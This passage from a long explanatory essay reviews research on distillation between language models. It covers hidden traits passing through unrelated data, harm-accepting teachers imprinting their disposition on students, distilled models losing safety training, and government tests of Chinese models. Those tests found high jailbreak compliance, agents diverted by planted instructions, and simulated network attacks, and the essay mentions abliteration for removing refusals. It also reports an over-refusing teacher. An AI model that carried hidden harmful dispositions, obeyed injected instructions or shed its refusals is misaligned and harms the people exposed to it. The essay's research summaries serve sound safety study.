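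Cloud and colleagues prove that this can happen in any neural network if the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, such as naming owls more often, and this moves its weights by $\varepsilon\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on inputs $x$ of any kind, which moves its weights in the direction $\Delta_S$. Let $J(x)$ describe how the outputs on $x$ change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$, and the student's step reduces that difference. If training penalises the square of the difference, then

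$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\;\approx\;2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|J(x)\,\Delta_T\big\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, because the overlap between the two steps is a square and can't be negative. Unless that overlap is exactly zero, small enough steps also make the student better at the teacher's goal, even if the inputs are unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers when the goal concerns owls.

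The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the student's step then mostly closes the much larger gap between the two starting models. Real training also takes many steps on sampled and filtered text, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

Experiments with different models mostly fit the theorem. Number sequences didn't reliably pass an animal preference between GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in either direction. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that those two share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, said that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model.

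The 2026 paper relaxes that condition slightly. In a test with small networks that classify handwritten digits, a student with different starting weights picked up some of the teacher's ability if it had first learned to imitate the teacher's starting state. A company that distils successive versions of a rival's model might meet this looser condition to some degree, but the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers.

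### A few tokens and a single direction

Two proposed explanations describe different parts of the process. The first, from Simon Schrodi and colleagues, concerns which tokens carry the trait. Suppose one teacher is prompted to love owls and another to love cats. Given the same partial list of numbers, they would usually continue it with the same token, but at a few positions they would choose different ones, which Schrodi and colleagues call **divergence tokens**. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found that training on these tokens alone kept the effect, while leaving them out weakened it. The paper also measured how much each token's probability depended on the teacher's bias. In an average training example, five tokens accounted for about 70% of the total.

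The other explanation concerns what the student learns from those tokens. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a certain behaviour, such as mentioning cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a system prompt acts much like such a vector and that the student learns to imitate it. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average change that the prompt makes to the activations $h$:

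$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they added the student's shift to a model that had not been fine-tuned, that model showed the preference too. But undoing the shift in the student removed only a little over half of the preference, so a single direction doesn't explain all of it.

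This account explains two failures of transfer. Preferences for some animals never pass to the student, and Blank and colleagues found that these tend to be animals the vector can't make the model prefer. Of the 16 animals they tested on Qwen2.5-7B, steering had no effect for four, including raccoons and giraffes, and none of those four preferences passed to the student. The account also explains why transfer between unrelated models is weak. A vector that makes a model favour cats also changes which numbers it tends to write, and that side effect differs from model to model. Adding the vector for a trait to the OLMo model made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait.

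### How easily the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Many experiments fine-tune with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the preference passed to the student only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and that it did not pass when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt.

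Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the first of these findings came from using the same learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for every size of add-on. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest add-ons passed the preference most strongly. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, the preference passed strongly even when they trained all the weights.

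The risk therefore depends partly on the amount of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. The campaigns that Anthropic alleges would have supplied millions of exchanges. But the teachers in these experiments had a prompt pushing them hard towards one preference, which a commercial model answering ordinary questions doesn't have.

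Feng and colleagues point out that the same data can pass a trait to the student strongly in one training run and hardly at all in another. Nobody can tell from the teacher's answers alone which of its traits a student will acquire.

### Correct answers from a harm-accepting teacher

The experiments on subliminal learning mostly use number lists, favourite animals and a student that starts as a copy of its teacher. Distilling a rival's model is different because the teacher answers useful questions and the student usually starts from another company's weights. Tang and Yen tested a setup much closer to distilling a rival's model.

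The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. One scenario concerned a change with a 2% chance of injuring someone. They trained one version of the model to hold the change until the risk was gone, and another to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. This produced a harm-avoiding teacher and a harm-accepting teacher that were about equally good at mathematics, science and following instructions.

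Both teachers and the original model then answered science and technical questions that had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept the roughly 6,900 questions that every version answered correctly, and for each one used one correct answer from each teacher. None of the training text contained a harmful request or a refusal. Tang and Yen trained three students on each teacher's answers, using the same questions and settings each time so that only the teacher differed.

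ManagerBench, the test used to measure the effect, makes a model running some operation choose between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, a delivery company's AI can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two students listed almost the same pros and cons, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes because the risk was small and other companies already accepted it, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe routes.

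The table shows how often each student avoided the harm.

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |
| Ministral-8B (Mistral) | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 points |

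Tang and Yen call this lasting shift towards the teacher's disposition **imprinting**. The evidence for it is the difference in behaviour between students of different teachers. Comparing a student with itself before distillation is less informative, because two of the three students avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher.

The figures of 27.7 and 23.5 points are the largest from three training runs. The other two runs gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The gap was statistically significant in every run, but its size is uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B also comes from the same company as the teacher, so Granite and Ministral are better evidence that a disposition can pass from one company's model to another's.

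Students of the harm-avoiding teacher were more often too cautious when only property was at risk. In ManagerBench scenarios of this kind, where the sensible choice is to carry on, Qwen2.5-7B did so 95% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, but 85% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Some of what passed to the students was therefore general caution rather than concern for people. The effect also didn't extend to every kind of safety behaviour, since the students' willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern by teacher.

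The results were weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap was about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral-8B and less than 1 for Granite. The Mistral teachers differed by 27 points and the Qwen teachers by 31, so a smaller difference between the teachers can't explain most of the drop. Ministral-8B showed a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-7B even though it came from the same company as its teacher. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause, and their results don't support a prediction about any particular pair of models.

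### What the disposition depends on

Tang and Yen then looked for the part of the answers that carried the disposition. They marked every position where the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the token that appears there and the other teacher would choose a different one. These divergence tokens made up about 2% of the text, and the most common were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting symbols. Tang and Yen trained some new students without those positions and others without an equal number of random positions.

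They also tried on-policy distillation, with the teacher only scoring the students' own answers.

| How the student trained | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| On the full answers | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Without random tokens | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Without divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |
| On the teacher's scores only | 7.4 points | 9.1 points |

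Leaving out the divergence tokens removed more than half of Granite's gap and hardly affected its accuracy on technical questions. The result for Qwen is less convincing, because its gap of 19.6 points is within the range of the three ordinary runs. A significant gap remained in both cases, so the other 98% of the text must carry some of the disposition too.

The gaps in the last row show that a disposition can pass to a student that never trains on a sentence its teacher wrote. These gaps are smaller, but they come from a different training method with its own settings, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on the teacher's text.

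In another test, Tang and Yen had each of the untrained students paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. The gap remained in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, although it ranged from under 4 points to over 26. The choice of rewriter also affected the results. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the original teacher's answers, it avoided harm less often than before if Ministral had rewritten them, and more often if Granite had.

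The paraphrases weren't very thorough, however. Over 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new version, and about two-thirds were divergence tokens again. The test shows that a disposition can survive light rewriting, but not that it is independent of the teacher's vocabulary.

Tang and Yen also tested whether later training could remove the disposition. They used preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. After training on 5,000 pairs about safety, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 66% of the time, up from 28%. The student of the original teacher also improved, from 45% to 73%. The difference between them shrank from about 17 points to 7, but for Qwen it only shrank from about 15 points to 13. So a distiller may be able to make its student safer than the teacher, but a student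 that started with a safer teacher could still be safer after the same training.

### Why one trait crossed between families and the other didn't

Cloud and colleagues found that traits rarely pass between unrelated models, whereas Tang and Yen found that they often do. These results are compatible because the theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough for some transfer, but doesn't rule out transfer by another route.

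The difference most likely comes from the kind of text. A number list contains only digits, spaces and punctuation. If a prompt about owls makes a model slightly more likely to write 574, that link depends on the model's particular weights, and there is no reason to expect it in a model with other weights. A worked answer to a physics question contains thousands of choices among ordinary words, and models from different companies learn similar associations for those words from similar web pages.

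Research on other kinds of text supports this explanation. In experiments described by Feng and colleagues, Andrew Draganov and colleagues prompted a teacher model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, while answering everyday requests, then filtered out every answer that seemed to refer to it. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Later researchers found that the answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often detect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that carefully selected preference data can also pass hidden traits to different models, and describes a method that can recover from that data prompts reflecting the trait.

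The answers in Tang and Yen's experiments may contain similar traces. The harm-avoiding teacher had trained on endings such as holding a change until it is safe, and "hold" was often a divergence token for that teacher but never for the harm-accepting one. The harm-accepting teacher's training had included rounding a risk down and treating widely spread harm as lighter, and its distinctive words included "round" and "spread". The scenarios may have made each teacher more likely to use certain words, which another company's model could associate with caution or with risk. The experiments don't test this idea, and it doesn't explain why the Mistral teachers had so little effect.

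The number experiments don't rule out transfer between families entirely either. Feng and colleagues found some when they tried it, but it was weak.

### Paraphrases by a biased teacher

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether wording can carry a trait when the meaning stays fixed. They had GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrase 1,000 sentences they had written with another model's help. Other models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases.

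When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, the student's preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a student whose teacher had no such prompt. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 or 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the result.

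This is good evidence that a student can acquire a preference that contradicts its training text. The biased teacher did the paraphrasing, so the result doesn't show whether the preference would survive rewording by a different paraphraser. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, so the result may also depend on their shared starting weights.

### Neither an idea nor the wording

These results count against the claim that distillation takes only ideas. Someone who read all 6,900 of the harm-accepting teacher's answers would learn some physics and chemistry, but nothing about when to risk hurting a pedestrian, so the disposition isn't an idea that the text conveys. In the paraphrasing experiment, the student learned the opposite of what was written in the text.

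A teacher's disposition doesn't seem to be expression, since a student can show it in sentences that share none of the teacher's wording. The disposition also survived when another model reworded the answers, though the paraphrases kept most of the vocabulary. The test in which students received only scores is stronger evidence, because those students trained only on their own sentences.

In ordinary distillation, the teacher's small choices of wording carry the disposition to the student, and Gisler and colleagues' results support this. A provider might rightly reply that the disposition is therefore still a product of expression. But many of those choices are between one common word and another, or about where to put a comma. Together they amount to something like a writer's style, which copyright doesn't generally protect on its own.

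A defender of the idea-expression distinction can answer that copyright needn't cover everything a text carries. A novelist's spelling may reveal where she grew up, and her choice of words may show early signs of an illness. This information is neither an idea in the novel nor part of its protected expression, and nobody thinks the law has a gap because she can't own it. Copyright protects original expression and leaves everything else free to copy, whether or not it counts as an idea, and that includes a disposition that passes through a text unnoticed.

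This is a good answer to the legal objection. A provider can't turn its model's disposition into property just by showing that the law has no name for it. But anyone who gives this answer can no longer claim that a distiller takes only ideas, because they have accepted that the text also carries something else.

Habits that pass to the student can also count as copied, if the test is whether the teacher's answers changed how the student behaves. Tang and Yen tested this directly by changing only the teacher and keeping the questions, starting weights and settings the same. By that test, the Granite student copied part of the Qwen teachers' policy but very little of the Mistral teachers'.

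A distiller may not want the student to learn the teacher's habit of asking first. Suppose it collects answers like the one about the slow script and deletes the question about the old file from each, so that the student will work without interruptions. The student would then have no example of the teacher asking. It might still ask more often than if it had learned from a more reckless teacher, because the remaining advice about lists and sets came from a model that asks first.

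## Whether safety training passes to the student, and what spreads

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude and warned that this could harm the public as well as Anthropic. It said that US companies build safeguards to stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or launch cyberattacks, and that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Dangerous capabilities could then spread, it warned, "with many protections stripped out entirely". The announcement doesn't describe a test of any distilled model. Its claim is clearly right about some safeguards, but the experimental results for others conflict.

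### Safeguards inside and outside the model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, distinguishes two kinds of safeguards. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block requests on certain subjects, run alongside the model. Model-level safeguards are built into the model by safety training.

A provider's monitoring and account checks also run outside the model. Claude's answers don't contain that software, so a student can't acquire it from them. Anthropic is right that a distilled model lacks these safeguards, but so does any model a rival builds from scratch. A distiller that runs its own chatbot can add its own filters.

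Safety training could pass to a student, because the teacher's refusals and warnings appear in the text the student learns from. But the student starts from its own weights and may already have had safety training from its own developer, so distillation could give it some of the teacher's caution or damage the caution it already had. To tell which has happened, researchers need to compare the student with the same model before distillation, or with a copy that learned from a different teacher.

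### Training on refusals

If safety training passes through text, the obvious way to pass it on is to train the student on refusals. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this between models to make the weaker ones safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried it with a commercial teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. The researchers sent o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (requests meant to get past a model's safety training) in ten languages and fine-tuned three open-weight students on the replies. They then tested each student on 3,150 other harmful prompts. The table shows how often each student gave an unsafe answer.

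| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |

The teacher's figure was 3.1%, so all three students moved away from it, although Llama's change was too small to be statistically significant. About a third of o1-mini's replies were borderline: safe, but close to harmful subjects. Some, for example, discussed controversial history or steered a risky role-play somewhere harmless. A student may learn from these replies to engage with such requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. Removing the borderline replies from the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it.

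The students also lost 5 to 8 points on a mathematics test, which suggests that the training overwrote abilities unrelated to safety. Zhang and colleagues didn't train other students on the same amount of harmless text, so it's hard to know how much of the damage came from o1-mini's replies and how much from fine-tuning itself.

*SafeSteer* (2026) reports more success with on-policy distillation. Its teacher had been pushed so far towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned its safety behaviour but still answered harmless requests normally. So a developer who wants to pass on caution can do so with a suitable method, but a rival seeking coding skill has no reason to try.

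### Harmless answers from a weakened teacher

Distillers mostly collect answers to ordinary requests. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal passes to a student trained on such answers.

They used two chat models with 7 billion weights each, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. For each, they calculated a steering vector $v$ for refusal by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They then added $\alpha v$ to the teacher's activations as it wrote, where a negative $\alpha$ suppresses refusal. The weakened teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same model family trained on its answers. A control student trained on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts. König and colleagues put 100 harmful requests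 to every model and calculated the share of the teacher's change that reached the student:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's rate}-\text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate}-\text{normal teacher's rate}}$$

Each rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| $\alpha$ | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | $\tau$ for Llama-2 | $\tau$ for Qwen2.5 |
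|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

At the strongest setting, the Qwen student answered 60 of the 100 harmful requests after training only on replies to harmless ones. The Llama student's safety training held up until the teacher's was almost entirely gone.

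König and colleagues didn't test students of a teacher pushed in a random direction, so disturbing the teacher in any direction may produce some of the effect. At $\alpha=-0.25$, 19% of the Llama teacher's test answers were garbled. The experiment is limited evidence about rivals' models, because the teacher and student came from the same family, and subliminal learning is much weaker between unrelated models. Also, no company sells access to a chatbot with its refusals switched off. The result is more relevant to a developer who uses an altered open-weight model as a teacher.

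### Harmless answers from a normal teacher

A student can also lose its caution when nothing is wrong with the teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models from larger ones in the same families, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The students learned from the teachers' probabilities and the dataset's reference answers.

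Budathoki and colleagues varied the prompt template, which is the formatting around each example. Some students saw the examples in a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, while others saw the same examples as plain text. The researchers also trained students on the reference answers alone, with no teacher. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests each model answered on two tests.

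| Student and test | Before | Teacher, plain text | Teacher, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
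| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Training with the chat template made every student less safe than training on plain text did. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals depend partly on the markers for each turn, and that training on thousands of helpful replies in the same format weakens the link between those markers and refusing. The students' activations fit this explanation. In Gemma, chat-template training greatly changed the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and halved the gap between the two kinds of request, while plain-text training hardly moved that direction.

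As the last column shows, training without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. For LLaMA on HarmBench, distillation did considerably more damage. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on harmless examples, and a developer using human-written answers would face it too.

An odd result also makes me cautious about the explanation. When the student used the chat template but the teacher read plain text, Gemma answered only 18% of the SORRY-Bench requests. If the student's format were the main cause, as Budathoki and colleagues argue, that figure should have been much higher.

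This study applies better to distillation within one company than between rivals. The students needed the teacher's probabilities, which providers of closed models mostly withhold. The training data also contained general instructions rather than the code or reasoning that distillers are accused of collecting.

### The students of R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known teacher with public students. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek gave R1 a round of reinforcement learning on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but documented no safety training for the smaller models it distilled from R1.

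*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, compared six of these students with chat models released by Alibaba and Meta. It used a Chinese safety benchmark that covers discrimination and "violation of values", among other things. One part tests whether models can identify risky content in multiple-choice questions, and another counts harmful replies to risky questions.

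| Model family and size | Risks identified: chat model | Risks identified: R1 student | Harmful replies: chat model | Harmful replies: R1 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

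The China Unicom researchers conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. Four of the six students got worse at identifying risks, but four of the six gave fewer harmful replies.

A bigger problem is that the researchers treat the chat models as the students' starting points. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) lists the starting points of four students, and all four were base models, which had been pretrained but not chat-trained. For each of those four, the table compares two versions of the same base model, one trained on R1's 800,000 samples and one trained further by its developer. It can't show that distillation removed safety training from these students, because they never had the chat models' safety training.

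Tsatsos also trained a simple classifier on each base model's activations to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, and found that it worked almost equally well on the R1 student without changes. Distillation therefore preserves this useful signal, and a student may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. But the classifier partly detects alarming vocabulary, since it flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

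Restoring some safety afterwards seems to take fairly little training. The China Unicom researchers fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and reasoning. Accuracy at identifying risks rose by 10.7 points, refusals rose by 18.4 points, and reasoning scores hardly changed.

In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a student without its original training data. Their method slightly changes the weights so that the student favours good answers over bad ones, and uses a substitute dataset to keep its other predictions close to what they were. It improved scores for truthfulness and ethics by 1.6% to 8.6%. The students were small, with at most 1.2 billion weights, and the researchers didn't test refusals. They compared each student only with its repaired version, so their results don't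 measure how much trustworthiness was lost in distillation.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that R1-0528, the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the US models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

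These figures show that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse. They don't show why, because CAISI compared different companies' models and had no version of R1-0528 trained without American models' outputs. DeepSeek may simply have put less effort into safety training.

Filters can also distort such comparisons. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in July 2026, it ran the model from its weights on its own servers, while the American models had their developers' system-level safeguards switched on. Part of any gap therefore comes from filters, which no student could have learned. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). A model can learn to refuse a suspicious question and still do the same work when it is presented as a technical task.

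American officials accuse Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with Claude's outputs. A joint evaluation by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic warned about this combination of capability and weak safeguards, but Kimi K3 might have behaved the same way if it had been built without any of Claude's answers.

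Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service with its filter on, and on another company's servers without the filter. This is a sensible way to separate the filter's effects from the model's, but reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second, so differences between the results can't be attributed to the filter alone.

Much depends on the student's own developer. CAISI found that an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. Moonshot's models presumably didn't learn to do this from Claude.

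### What the distiller asks for

A distiller gets only the kinds of answers it asks for. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning. Suppose a distiller sends 100,000 coding requests and the teacher refuses 100 of them. If the distiller keeps only answers whose code passes its tests, it will discard all 100 refusals without intending to remove safety behavior.

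CTGT, an AI lab in San Francisco, ran a test that shows the effect of this selection. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT wondered whether a student would pick up a DeepSeek model's political censorship. CTGT trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on the DeepSeek model's answers about finance, and the censorship didn't transfer, according to the lab's post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. A reader replied that this was self-evident, because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The experiments on subliminal learning make the result less obvious than that, but the reader's point applies equally to safety, because a student trained on Claude's code will see very few of Claude's refusals.

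Selection can also keep dangerous skills out of the file. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development, compared with 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may be part of the reason, because they block advanced questions about cyberattacks and so prevent a distiller from collecting the answers. That's plausible, though Moonshot could also just be behind. If the filters do contribute, they limit what a student learns from Claude even though the student can't inherit them.

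Some alleged campaigns were less selective. If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic claims, they would have collected Claude's refusals along with its other answers, though they could still have deleted the refusals.

### Four things that could spread

**A capable student without safeguards** is the most likely result when a rival collects coding answers and does little safety training of its own. Reasoning traces pass on skill efficiently, but the choice of prompts keeps most refusals out of the training data. The student in this case never acquired safeguards. Releasing the weights makes the problem much worse, because anyone can then run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take it back. According to The Decoder, the British institute calls the growing cyber skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk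 of misuse".

**Loss of the student's own safety training** has the best experimental support, because Budathoki's and Max Zhang's groups both compared student models before and after distillation. This loss probably matters less for a large lab, which can do its safety training after distillation, than for a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a file of Claude's answers and uploads the result. Every open-weight release gives more people the chance to remove a model's safety training by accident.

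**Inherited misalignment** requires a teacher that is already misaligned or has lost its refusals. The experiments show that it can pass through harmless text, mainly when teacher and student are closely related. It is therefore a greater risk among open-weight models, where people publish altered versions and others train on them, than for a lab that distils Claude. König and colleagues ask whether the damage could build up over several rounds of distillation. It would shrink if each student inherited the highest share they measured, 0.61, and nothing else went wrong. A student's student would then have 37% of the original teacher's damage, and the next student 23%. Nobody has tested whether the share stays constant.

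There is also some evidence that students **inherit caution**. Tang and Yen's students avoided harm more often after learning from a harm-avoiding teacher, even though none of the training text was about safety. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B may be another example. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the model skipped reinforcement learning and learned to reason by distillation from a larger Qwen model. Yet before Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained it further, it gave unsafe answers less than half as often as Llama-3-8B. However, its refusals may have come from another part of its training.

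A student model keeps its inherited caution when its weights are shared, but people who download the model can remove it. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a way of removing a model's refusals, and notes that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Inherited caution therefore offers little protection against someone who wants to build a weapon. It offers more protection against accidents, since a person who lets an agent tidy a project folder doesn't want to remove its habit of asking before it deletes things.

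A well-behaved teacher could therefore pass on some good behaviour, most likely the habits that show up in the work distillers want. A dataset of Claude's coding answers might show its care with other people's files thousands of times, but it will rarely include a refusal to discuss a pathogen. This is also a small reason to doubt that blocking distillers always makes the world safer, because a lab that can't learn from a careful model may turn to a careless one.

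### How large the effect is

Nobody has measured any of these outcomes in a leading model. Sokhansanj argues that policymakers don't know whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, or whether it "transfers or strips away safeguards". Sokhansanj also asks whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help to malicious users. If they do, distilling Claude adds little to the danger. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* criticises Anthropic's announcement for calling distillation normal in general but illicit when a few actors do it, without giving enough detail about the illicit use.

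The sceptics are right that the evidence is limited. The experiments that compared refusals before and after distillation used students with 14 billion weights or fewer. Leading labs also train their models in many other ways after any distillation, and those later stages could remove the effects or make them worse.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a test that could be used for the habit in the slow-script example. A teacher learns to delete things whenever it can, then carries out tasks where deletion is never appropriate, such as reading files and writing reports. The student trains only on records of those tasks. If the student deletes far more often than an undistilled baseline, it has inherited the habit.

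A similar test of Kimi K3 would need a second version that was never trained on Claude's answers. Without one, governments can measure how dangerous the released model is, as the British and American institutes did, but they can't tell how much of the danger came from Claude.

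## How governments define the wrong

American officials accuse Chinese companies of theft by distillation but accept that distillation is a normal research technique, so they have to say what makes some of it wrong. Three texts from 2026 contain different answers. On 15 April, two Republican members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" (NSTM-4, summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). In September, three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale.

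| | Bill, as introduced | Memorandum | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Legitimate if the model owner's terms allow it | Legitimate in itself | Legitimate in itself |
| Scale | No minimum | "Industrial-scale" | "Industrial scale" |
| Deceptive access | Sufficient but not necessary | Proxy accounts and jailbreaks | Resold access, pooled subscriptions, evaded location limits |
| Purpose | Training or improving any other model | Extracting capabilities | Catching up with US models |
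| Nationality | Any foreign distiller; American teacher | Foreign, mainly Chinese | China-based companies |
| What follows | Public list, vote on export limits, optional sanctions | Shared intelligence | Recommended defences |

None of these definitions depends on how closely the student model resembles its teacher. Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

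### A bill about theft that turns on contracts

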